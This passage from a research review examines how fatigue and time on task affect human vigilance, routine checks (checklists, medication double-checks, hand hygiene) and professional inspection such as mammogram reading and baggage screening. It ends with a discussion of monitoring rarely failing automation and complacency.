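Nayantara Santhi and colleagues studied how sleep loss affects searches for rare targets. According to an announcement by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (2007), 31 people stayed in a controlled laboratory for 36 hours and searched for a target among other items every two hours. The longer they had been awake, the faster they searched and the more mistakes they made. Rested people also give up sooner when targets are rare, so sleep loss may strengthen an existing tendency. However, Lim and Dinges found no shift, on average, towards speed at the expense of accuracy.

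Santhi thought that searches for rare targets "may be especially vulnerable" to sleep loss. The announcement, which describes a conference abstract, doesn't support the word "especially" because it mentions no comparison with common targets. Sleep loss might have harmed a search for common targets just as much. The announcement also gives no error rates and doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

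### Unpredictable timing and rare targets

Of the four differences between watching and checking, unpredictable timing has the strongest evidence. Sleep-deprived people drift in and out of attention, so they are most likely to miss brief signals that come at unpredictable times. This conclusion is partly inferred from how lapses work, because none of these experiments compared the psychomotor vigilance test with an otherwise identical version with regular timing.

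Having to respond to every signal offers little protection against the effects of sleep loss. The psychomotor vigilance test requires this, and performance drops most on simple tests like it.

Sleep loss also does more harm when people don't know what will happen, at least once they have to change what they are doing. The evidence comes from Masterplanner and the reversal experiments, which were small but had consistent results. An inspector may therefore recognise a familiar fault after a sleepless night but be slow to realise that an unfamiliar reading calls for a different response.

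Researchers don't yet know whether sleep loss does more harm when targets are rare. Lapses in attention alone wouldn't necessarily reduce detection of rare targets more than common ones. Suppose rested people detect 90% of common targets and 70% of rare ones, and sleep loss makes them inattentive 17% of the time in both cases. Detection would fall by 15 points for common targets, to about 75%, and by 12 points for rare ones, to about 58%. The drop is smaller for rare targets because rested people already miss more of them.

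Sleep loss would harm the detection of rare targets more than common ones only if sleepy people lapsed more often when little was happening, or became more reluctant to report a target. Both are plausible, but testing them would require the same people to search the same display for common and rare targets, both when rested and after a night without sleep.

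## How well does routine checking hold up under fatigue?

Tired people may skip a check, do it carelessly, or do it as instructed and still pass a faulty item. A study can measure one of these failures and miss the others. Two signatures on a drug chart, for example, don't show that both nurses read the label or that either would have noticed a wrong dose.

The best evidence on fatigue is about skipped checks. Research on whether checks catch faults has mostly studied how checks fail, without measuring how tired the checkers were.

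### Skipped checks

Hospital staff should clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off from Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 13.7 million of these occasions, involving 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals. Units on the soap and sanitizer dispensers read the caregivers' badges, according to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*. Under this system, caregivers were expected to clean their hands on the way in and on the way out if they stayed for at least 20 seconds, The Pharmaceutical Journal reports.

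Staff cleaned their hands about 43% of the time in their first hour at work and 35% of the time in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website. Dai and colleagues used regression to estimate the drop at 8.7 percentage points.

Fatigue is a plausible cause of the drop, which was larger when work was more intense. People also complied more after longer breaks between shifts. Both the drop and the recovery after a longer break were larger the more hours people had worked in the previous week. But the study can't separate the effects of time on task and sleep loss, because a longer break gives people more time to sleep as well as time away from work.

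Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure to clean hands. Staff skipped hand cleaning on about 57% of occasions in the first hour of a shift, when they had just arrived, and 65% in the last. Some of the apparent skipping may be measurement error, since a caregiver who used a pocket bottle of gel would presumably count as not having cleaned her hands.

Hand-washing is routine and predictable, but it isn't really a check, because staff don't compare anything with a standard and nobody is waiting for an answer. It does show what can happen to a simple duty that people can drop without anyone noticing. According to ScienceBlog, Dai suggested that caregivers under pressure protect their main tasks, such as assessing patients and giving out medicines, and treat hand-washing as less important. If so, routine checks may be among the first things tired people give up, however easy the checks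 are.

Food-safety inspectors also seem to do less as the day goes on. They caught fewer violations later in their shifts, and worked faster when working later than usual, according to Agri007's *Meat inspection varies* (2018), a blog post about the research in Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020). The paper's *Online Supplement* lists 5,328 inspections that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second.

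These inspectors turned up, so they didn't skip the whole check. But an inspection consists of many smaller checks, and a tired inspector can leave some out, look less closely or let a borderline problem go. The number of violations cited doesn't show which of these happened, because nobody knows how many violations there were to find. A decline over the day may also have causes other than fatigue. For example, an inspector who wants to get home on time may rush even if she isn't tired.

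Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a place that had done badly. This resembles the prevalence effect. A run of clean restaurants might make an inspector more lenient at the next one, even in the morning.

*Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that better scheduling could uncover hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year and prevent 19 million illnesses. The illness figure is much less certain than the fall in citations, because it also depends on how many illnesses each overlooked violation causes.

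### Careless checks in the cockpit

Airline checklists make it harder to skip a check because they usually involve two people. One pilot reads out an item, such as the landing gear. The other looks at it and gives a standard answer, which the first pilot confirms. For most normal checklists, the pilots first set the controls in a fixed sequence, called a flow, then use the list to confirm the most important ones.

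*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations from procedure on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines, which Berman, an airline pilot, watched from a spare seat in the cockpit. Of the deviations, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot, and 314 the primary work of operating the aircraft. Dismukes and Berman counted even trivial deviations, and mostly avoided calling them errors because some were sensible in the circumstances.

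| Checklist deviation | Times observed | Times someone caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the flow and setting items from the list | 48 | 1 |
| Answering without looking properly | 43 | 7 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Doing the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not starting the checklist | 13 | 10 |

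One of the airlines used ten checklists per flight. If that was typical, the crews should have started about 600 checklists. They failed to start 13, and in those cases the other pilot usually prompted them. Hospital staff, by contrast, skipped hand-washing more than half the time. Pilots have a colleague who is expecting the checklist, which probably explains much of the difference.

Careless checks were more common than missed ones, and harder for colleagues to catch. Someone caught 10 of the 13 failures to start a checklist, but only 18 of the other 181 checklist deviations. Even so, pilots did most checks properly. The ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. Because each item can go wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman put the deviation rate at well under 1% of opportunities.

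The larger number of monitoring deviations is weak evidence that monitoring is more fragile than checking, because about 140 of the 391 were failures to make one callout on time, "1,000 feet to go", as the aircraft approached its assigned altitude. Pilots missed it about a third of the time. This callout is routine and predictable, but the pilot has only a few seconds to make it before a chime sounds, often while doing something else. The failures therefore reflect short deadlines and competing tasks more than the difficulty of noticing rare events.

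Someone caught 35% of the primary deviations, 14% of the checklist deviations and 6% of the monitoring deviations. The rest did not all go unnoticed, because pilots sometimes see a deviation and say nothing. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made by flying first officers, but first officers corrected only 12.1% when the roles were reversed. First officers either noticed less or were more reluctant to challenge a senior colleague.

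Dismukes and Berman did not measure fatigue. They found no correlation between flight length and the number of deviations, but this is weak evidence that time on task made no difference, because half the flights lasted 1.3 hours or less and longer flights mainly add cruising time, when there are few checklists to do. Pilots on their first day together made a total of 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for pilots who had already spent a day together. If fatigue built up over a trip, getting used to each other may have reduced deviations more than fatigue increased them.

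The method has other limits. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test how consistently he recorded deviations. He also used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item, but head direction can't show whether they took in what was there.

### Looking without noticing

A pilot who answers "set" without checking may be remembering that she set the switch a moment ago. Or she may be confusing this flight with an earlier one, when she set the same switch. Dismukes and Berman think that other pilots do look, but see the position they expect, especially if they only glance. The Flight Safety Foundation describes eye-tracking studies at NASA that also found that pilots sometimes look at something without seeing it, or see what they expect.

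Failures in routine checking contributed to the crash of a Helios Airways flight in 2005. The cabin pressurisation switch was set to manual, and the crew missed this during their preflight preparations and again on the checklists before starting the engines and after takeoff. They later passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) describes 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were mainly due to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the mistake with the checklist. We can't calculate the failure rate of checklists from accidents, because a checklist that catches a mistake may prevent the accident.

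Toft and Mascie-Taylor proposed in 2005 that repeated checking can itself cause such failures, a phenomenon they called "involuntary automaticity". Toft and Gooderham explain in *Involuntary automaticity* (2009) that with practice, people no longer have to think through each step of a familiar task, which frees their attention for other things. A person who often does the same spoken double-check may start to do it automatically without realising. She says the right words and believes she is concentrating, but gives the items only superficial attention. If one of them is wrong, she may miss it and still be confident that everything is safe.

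One example is a radiotherapy patient whose treatment required a wedge, a device that weakens part of the radiation beam. Staff had not entered the wedge into the database that controlled the machine. Twelve radiographers, working in various pairs, gave the treatment and did a spoken double-check each time. At 14 of the 15 treatments, neither radiographer noticed that the screen showed "OUT" instead of "IN". The patient received 2.5 times the prescribed total dose.

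These misses almost certainly had a common cause. If each pair had an independent 50% chance of noticing the problem, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 1 in 16,000. Involuntary automaticity is one possible cause, but the radiographers may instead have come to see "OUT" as normal for this patient, whom each of them treated more than twice on average. A radiographer could then have read the word attentively without realising it was wrong.

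Toft and Gooderham blame involuntary automaticity on heavy workloads, tight deadlines and stress. Fatigue could plausibly make it worse, but their example provides no evidence of that. Their article mainly argues that staff who had warned managers about such conditions might use involuntary automaticity as a defence against a charge of negligence. To test the theory, researchers would have to vary how often people had done a check and see whether they missed more faults after more repetitions.

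In the experiments by Schneider and colleagues, people practised finding targets, and practice made the targets easier to detect. A pilot whose switches are almost always in the right position mostly practises saying "set". That response can also become automatic, but practising it doesn't train the pilot to notice a fault, so involuntary automaticity doesn't necessarily conflict with the experimental findings.

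### Double-checks of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that in practice the check ranges from two independent verifications to one nurse confirming what the other has just said. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workplaces, the lack of a second nurse and some nurses' belief that there is little need for the check among the reasons that nurses don't follow the procedure.

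*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 medication errors that were already present when nurses did the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise that it was wrong. In the other 15, they apparently left that step out of the check, so a more complete check might have caught about half the errors.

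Those 14 misses are consistent with involuntary automaticity, and the nurses were presumably under the kind of pressure that Toft and Gooderham describe. But an emergency is far from monotonous, and a nurse may also miss an error because she doesn't know the correct dose or miscalculates it. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the simulation did not test fatigue.

Staff can also notice problems without completing the formal check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items but identified or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

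Double-checking may still prevent some errors in ordinary care. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking therefore had 29% fewer errors, or about one error prevented for every 1,160 medicines. The older study's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

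*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a later systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparisons did not establish whether the two checks were independent. A poor result could therefore mean either that double-checking doesn't work or that nurses weren't doing it.

### Rare faults in routine checks

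A routine check that almost never finds a fault is also a search for a rare event. This makes it hard to compare fatigue's effects on routine checking and anomaly detection, because the result depends on which items we count.

Suppose a nurse checks 1,000 medicines, of which three are wrong. She always recognises an error if she looks properly, but if she doesn't look properly, she says "correct" out of habit. She looks properly at 95% of the medicines when rested but only 80% when tired.

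| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines for which she gives an answer | 100% | 100% |
| Medicines she judges correctly, on average | 99.985% | 99.94% |
| Wrong medicines she misses, on average | 5% | 20% |

When tired, the nurse misses four times as many errors, but the hospital would see no change if it counted completed checks and almost none if it counted correct answers. If researchers compared her overall accuracy with a control-room operator's hit rate, routine checking would look almost unaffected by fatigue. If they compared hit rates for both, they might find no difference.

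None of the field studies above provides that comparison. The hospital and food-safety studies follow people through their working day but can't show what share of faults they missed. The aviation and medication studies show that people overlook faults, but not whether tired people overlook more.

Requiring people to answer gives only limited protection, because they can still drift toward giving the usual answer, as they did in Skinner and colleagues' image-labelling experiment. A person who approves one request after another from an AI agent may do the same.

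Knowing exactly what to look for should help more, at least against growing caution. Anyone who looks at a console and knows it should read "IN" can easily tell that "OUT" is wrong, so sensitivity (d′) is very high. With a d′ of 6, raising the response criterion (c) from 0 to 1, which means responding more cautiously, lowers the hit rate only from 99.9% to 97.7%. With a d′ of 2, which might describe a faint or ambiguous signal, the same rise lowers it from 84% to 50%. If fatigue mainly made people more cautious, it should harm a check of clear readings much less than a watch for ambiguous ones.

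During a lapse of attention, a person can miss even an obvious fault because they aren't processing what they see. If they pause halfway down a checklist, they lose only time. But if they keep saying "set" without checking, they can miss a fault as easily as an operator who looks away from a screen.

To find out how often this happens, researchers need a job in which people must give an answer for every item, faults are rare, and someone can check afterwards which items were faulty. Baggage screening and breast cancer screening nearly meet these conditions, and both have produced a lot of data on how detection changes with time at work.

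## Do professional inspectors show the same decline at work?

Breast-screening readers in England did not miss significantly more cancers as a session went on, and baggage screeners at a European airport did not miss significantly more test threats on night shifts. These are two of the largest datasets on detection at work, and they are strong evidence against the idea that the declines seen in laboratories occur in every job. Other field data do show declines, but mostly small ones.

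### A million women's mammograms

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 readers who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. In the English screening programme, two readers look at each woman's images separately and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The researchers counted how many women each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes. Biopsies showed which recalled women had cancer, and health records identified cancers found through symptoms in the next three years.

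Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Most recalls are false alarms, so the number of healthy women recalled fell by roughly a third. Readers also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. The number of cancers they detected per thousand women and their hit rate (sensitivity) did not change significantly. Most readers needed more than two hours to reach the 200th woman, while Mackworth's observers had lost much of their accuracy within half an hour.

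Recalls and reading times fell for both readers when one examined a batch forwards and the other backwards, so that a woman who came early for one came late for the other. Easier cases at the end of a session therefore could not explain the decline. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so quick readers with low recall rates choosing longer sessions could not explain it either. The researchers analysed only the first reader's decisions, since the second reader at most centres could see what the first had decided.

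The forward and backward batches came from a randomised trial, which Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*. If readers get worse towards the end of a batch, two readers who work in the same order will both be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order for one of them should help each catch cancers the other misses, so the pair should disagree more often and find more cancers. Software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women each, to be read in the same order or opposite orders. In some same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so that a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

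| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was significant. The confidence interval for cancer detection allows for at most about one extra cancer per 2,500 women, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of one per 2,000. There was also no benefit in the first and last five cases of a batch, where the readers' alertness should have differed most. But a typical batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and reversing its order can't offset fatigue that builds up over several batches. The 2024 analysis is better evidence about that longer-term fatigue because it includes longer sessions. The two studies draw on the same women and readers, so they aren't independent evidence.

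### How large a decline the English data allow

A non-significant result does not exclude a small decline. In the 2024 analysis, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 195 additional women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds of detection, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The data therefore rule out a collapse like the one in the moving-dots experiment, but not a loss of a few percentage points.

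Signal detection theory would predict a small loss if the readers only became more cautious. If a reader's d′ stays the same while her false alarm rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, her criterion has risen by about 0.2. If she detected 75% of cancers at the start, she would now detect about 68%, a drop that would fit within the interval.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also think readers' criterion changed and their d′ did not, but they suggest the change caused readers to miss few additional cancers, if any. English readers recall many women with only minimal signs of cancer. If a reader becomes slightly stricter, and most of the women she no longer recalls are in this group, she will avoid many false alarms and miss hardly any more cancers. The bell curves in the standard model have equal spread, but the real distributions may not.

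The readers' growing reluctance to recall women resembles the criterion shift in laboratory vigilance tasks. Together with their faster reading, it also fits the multiple-decision model. Breaks partly reversed the fall in recalls. Readers initially recalled 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and fewer after shorter breaks. Probability matching can't easily explain this recovery, or that of Mackworth's observers after a rest.

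### A small decline in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a decline. The study analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme and estimated performance at different positions in a batch. A batch ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the study's estimates.

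| Position in batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The radiologists missed 11.4% of cancers at the 10th position and 17.6% at the 300th. Nearly all of that increase can be attributed to greater caution about flagging cancers, because d′, which measures the ability to tell cancers from normal cases, barely changed. Their median reading time also fell from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers detected.

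These hit rates are too high because the study left out cancers that both radiologists missed. If both read the cases in the same order and tired late in the batch, the real decline could be steeper than the table shows. It could also be shallower, because Norwegian radiologists can sort their cases. The first three in a batch contained so many cancers that Backmann and colleagues suspected coworkers of pointing out suspicious cases. The study's estimates exclude those three, but if obvious cancers still tended to come early, the later ones would have been harder to find.

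The English and Norwegian results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian radiologists found 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the 10th position and 3.6 at the 200th. This 10% fall is well inside the English interval. Both results are compatible with a modest loss of detection from growing caution.

### Test threats at the airport

Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so airports measure detection with threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. When she reports a suspected threat, the system immediately tells her whether it was a stored image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports usually add these images to 1% to 4% of bags.

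Screeners at one airport judged about a third of the projected test images to be unrealistic, so their scores may not reflect how well they detect real threats. Buser and colleagues compared 474 screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images were more likely to catch the real items. A reasonably reliable score for one person required about 100 images, if they were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

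Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, used such data to compare shifts at a European airport. The 1,437 screeners inspected about four million bags and 82,251 test images, or about one test image for every 50 bags. This airport used test images of whole bags with the threat already inside, so staff could remove unrealistic images before screeners saw them.

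Screeners detected about 95% of the test threats. Their hit rate did not differ significantly whether their shifts began between midnight and 3 a.m., 3 and 6 a.m., or 6 and 8 a.m. The false alarm rate averaged 14%. It was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard morning shifts, and 0.45 points higher on early shifts. Screeners' speed rose and fell over the day roughly as laboratory studies of the body clock would predict, but their accuracy did not.

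The study used a very large sample of real work, so a large loss of detection on night shifts at this airport is very unlikely. A small loss is harder to rule out. Riz à Porta and colleagues found no significant effect on hits, but they did not estimate how large a difference their data could exclude. A small loss would also be hard to see because screeners already detected about 95% of the test threats. A drop in alertness that would cut detection of a difficult threat from 80% to 75% would cut detection of these test threats only from 95% to 93%.

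The results also don't show how tired the screeners were. Riz à Porta and colleagues inferred the start of each shift from the screening records and had no data on sleep. Screeners had some control over their hours, and many worked two or three similar shifts in a row, which may have helped their bodies adjust. False alarms rose by 16% in relative terms in the simulated-luggage study by Basner and colleagues, where volunteers worked a single night, compared with 2% at the airport.

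### Longer sessions and busy periods

Screening sessions in the shift study lasted about 20 minutes, because European rules require screeners to stop or change tasks after that long. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues got permission to test longer sessions for *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). Over four months, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit.

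Screeners with longer sessions detected a steady share of the test threats when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they examined bags faster and detected fewer of the threats as time went on. Buser and colleagues concluded that airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. The result is weaker evidence about a full hour of screening, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired and sessions averaged only 35 minutes.

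A 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, found the same pattern in test-image data from sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection stayed level when screeners worked slowly. When they examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled over the session.

The 2023 study measured workload as the number of images a screener got through per minute, which depends on the screener's own speed as well as the length of the queue. A screener who started to rush would count as having a high workload, so the decline may be due partly to rushing and not only to busy periods. In either case, detection was worse when screeners spent less time on each bag.

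### Radiologists and air traffic controllers during a shift

The effect of time of day can depend on a radiologist's experience. According to RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), researchers in Rhode Island compared recalls by hour in more than 40,000 tomosynthesis examinations, which produce hundreds of images of each breast, and 57,000 ordinary digital mammograms. For radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman after tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day. More experienced radiologists showed no such increase with either technique.

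If the trend held for eight hours, a radiologist who recalled 9% of women in the morning would recall about 19% by the end of the day. That would be a serious burden on healthy women, but it is the opposite of the growing caution in England and Norway. Perhaps tired novices prefer to recall a woman when they aren't sure what they are looking at. The figures cover only recalls and false alarms, so we can't tell from them whether the novices also missed more cancers. Backmann and colleagues cite another study in which breast radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms later in the day.

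Air traffic controllers also react more slowly after a shift. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) gave 17 controllers a three-minute reaction test before, during and after their shifts, and analysed 471 sessions. The controllers pressed a button each time a signal appeared, which was every three seconds. After a shift, more responses took longer than half a second. Misses, defined as responses that took more than a second, stayed rare and did not increase.

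Even before work, the controllers were slower than a comparison group of young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. Drogoul and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting fatigue, but the controllers were also nearly 20 years older on average. The test is a poor model of their job because its signals are frequent and perfectly regular, and each requires a response. The results show that a working shift can slow responses on a simple, predictable task, but not whether the controllers would have overlooked two aircraft on a collision course. In an older field study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

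In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are much more pessimistic about professional vigilance. They rely largely on a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in military, nuclear, healthcare, air traffic and lifeguarding work. They accept that laboratory results don't always transfer and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. Some of these jobs also differ from screening because the target, such as a swimmer in trouble, may be visible only briefly.

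### Why laboratory and field results differ

Control over the pace of work is the best-supported explanation. When inspectors set their own pace, a lapse of attention may only slow them down, as it does on a checklist. As this explanation predicts, screeners' hit rates held up at an unhurried pace and fell at a fast one. But readers in England worked faster as they went on and still showed no significant drop in detection, so speeding up is not always harmful. They spent longer on each woman than the Norwegian radiologists did, and may have had time to spare.

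Readers and screeners could also stop when they felt tired, which protects the public but makes the evidence harder to interpret. Readers who reached the 200th woman in a session had felt able to continue, and comparing sessions of similar length doesn't remove that problem. Late performance might have been worse if the researchers had decided when readers stopped.

Expertise alone doesn't prevent a decline. In a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional baggage screeners completed four one-hour blocks, and their hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six laboratory studies of medical images. According to Backmann and colleagues, hit rates fell over series of 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays and 100 chest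 CT scans, but not over shorter series of mammograms. Experience may still help, as the Rhode Island results suggest, and people may try harder when a patient's life depends on the answer.

Professionals don't always decline in the laboratory either. In *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019), security officers inspected simulated baggage for an hour, with or without a 10-minute break every 20 minutes. Both groups kept up their performance, although their readiness to report a threat shifted early on. The officers searched images that stayed in view, unlike the jumps of the hand on Mackworth's clock, so the difference between laboratory and field results is partly due to the tasks used.

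Short sessions could explain some of the airport results, since detection may not fall far in 20 minutes, but they can't explain the English mammography data, which cover sessions of two hours or more.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and second readers found 82 more. Such extra detections can't have hidden a decline in England, because the analysis there used only first readers' decisions. First readers might worry less about missing a cancer if they know a colleague will also look, but it is hard to see why that would keep their detection steady through a session.

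Test images are a plausible reason for the airport results. They show screeners a threat about once in 50 bags instead of almost never, and give them immediate feedback. But detection was stable in the English programme even though fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer and the programme added no test images, so frequent targets are not essential.

### Unfamiliar faults and brief warnings

Reading mammograms resembles routine checking because the reader must give an answer for every case, sets the pace, and knows what kinds of abnormality to look for. It resembles a night watch in a control room only in that cancer is rare. The English results therefore suggest that rarity does not lead to a large decline when those features of routine checking are present. They provide little evidence about an operator who must notice a brief warning at an unknown time and does not have to respond until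 it comes.

The data are even weaker evidence about how well inspectors detect faults that nobody has seen before. At the airport in the 2025 study of test images, each library held about 1,000 pictures showing each item from four angles, or roughly 250 known objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, but screeners could still learn to recognise many of the rest. Screeners who detect these familiar items at the end of a night shift may not detect a new kind of weapon.

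Undercover tests give a rough idea of how far test scores and real detection can differ. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an operation in which US airport staff missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, while the screeners in the European shift study detected 95% of projected threats. The tests took place at different airports, and the undercover testers were trying to avoid detection, so the gap reflects more than unfamiliarity with the items. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of fatigue. To measure that, an airport would have to send types of items missing from the library through its checkpoints early and late in the same screeners' shifts.

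## What happens when people monitor automation that rarely fails?

Unlike mammogram readers and baggage screeners, who must judge every case, a person who supervises an automated plant or a self-driving car usually has no decision to make, because the machine does the work and is nearly always right. Experiments show that people in this role can miss many failures. Time on task is one cause, but competing tasks and the machine's reliability can matter as much or more.

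### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator may be. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate. The operator of an automated plant then has to monitor whether the system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced if it isn't.

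Citing Norman Mackworth's research, Bainbridge wrote that nobody, however motivated, can keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that alarms must do it instead. But someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people don't watch a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log of readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

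The evidence suggests that relying on one person to notice a brief, rare event is risky, but not that sustained monitoring is impossible. Mackworth's observers lost only part of their accuracy in the first half-hour, and English mammogram readers showed no significant drop over much longer sessions.

Another of Bainbridge's arguments doesn't depend on vigilance, so the problem it describes would affect even a fully rested operator in the first minute of a shift. A company often installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person can. The operator then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging them either.

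An operator who notices a failure may still struggle to correct it. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may make a process swing back and forth when she takes control. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that much time. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is out of control.

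Sharpe and colleagues make a similar complaint more than 40 years later. They say that watching an automated system for rare failures is perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention, yet it is the role that automation most often leaves to people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, treats variation in human performance as an asset without which few of the usual safety remedies would work. An operator's ability to improvise could be invaluable in a failure that nobody planned for, but she has to notice the failure first.

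### Complacency and the vigilance decrement

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. It depends on the system's record and on what else the person has to do, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long they have been watching. The two are hard to separate at work, because an operator who has watched a system run perfectly for three hours may be tired of watching and also has three more hours of evidence that the system is reliable.

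Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, separated them by varying how consistent the automation was. They tested 40 people in two experiments. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), includes an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these.

Participants in that experiment used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between an aircraft's tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in total every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of these, and participants had ten seconds to notice and correct each one it missed. It missed two of the 16 at high reliability and seven at low reliability. Reliability stayed at one of these levels for half the participants and switched between them every ten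 minutes for the other half.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the group with changing reliability detected more of the malfunctions the computer missed in all 11 later blocks. Its hit rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the computer stopped detecting malfunctions altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

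Time on task can't explain this difference, because both groups worked for equally long. They also had the same other tasks, and the computer was equally reliable on average. The constant-reliability group's detection stayed low throughout, whereas in a vigilance decrement it usually starts high and then falls. Parasuraman and colleagues think people who use automation whose reliability doesn't change decide early how good it is and then stop questioning that view.

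The number of failures doesn't seem to explain the result. People whose computer always missed seven malfunctions did no better than those whose computer always missed two. But each of these subgroups presumably had only six people, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

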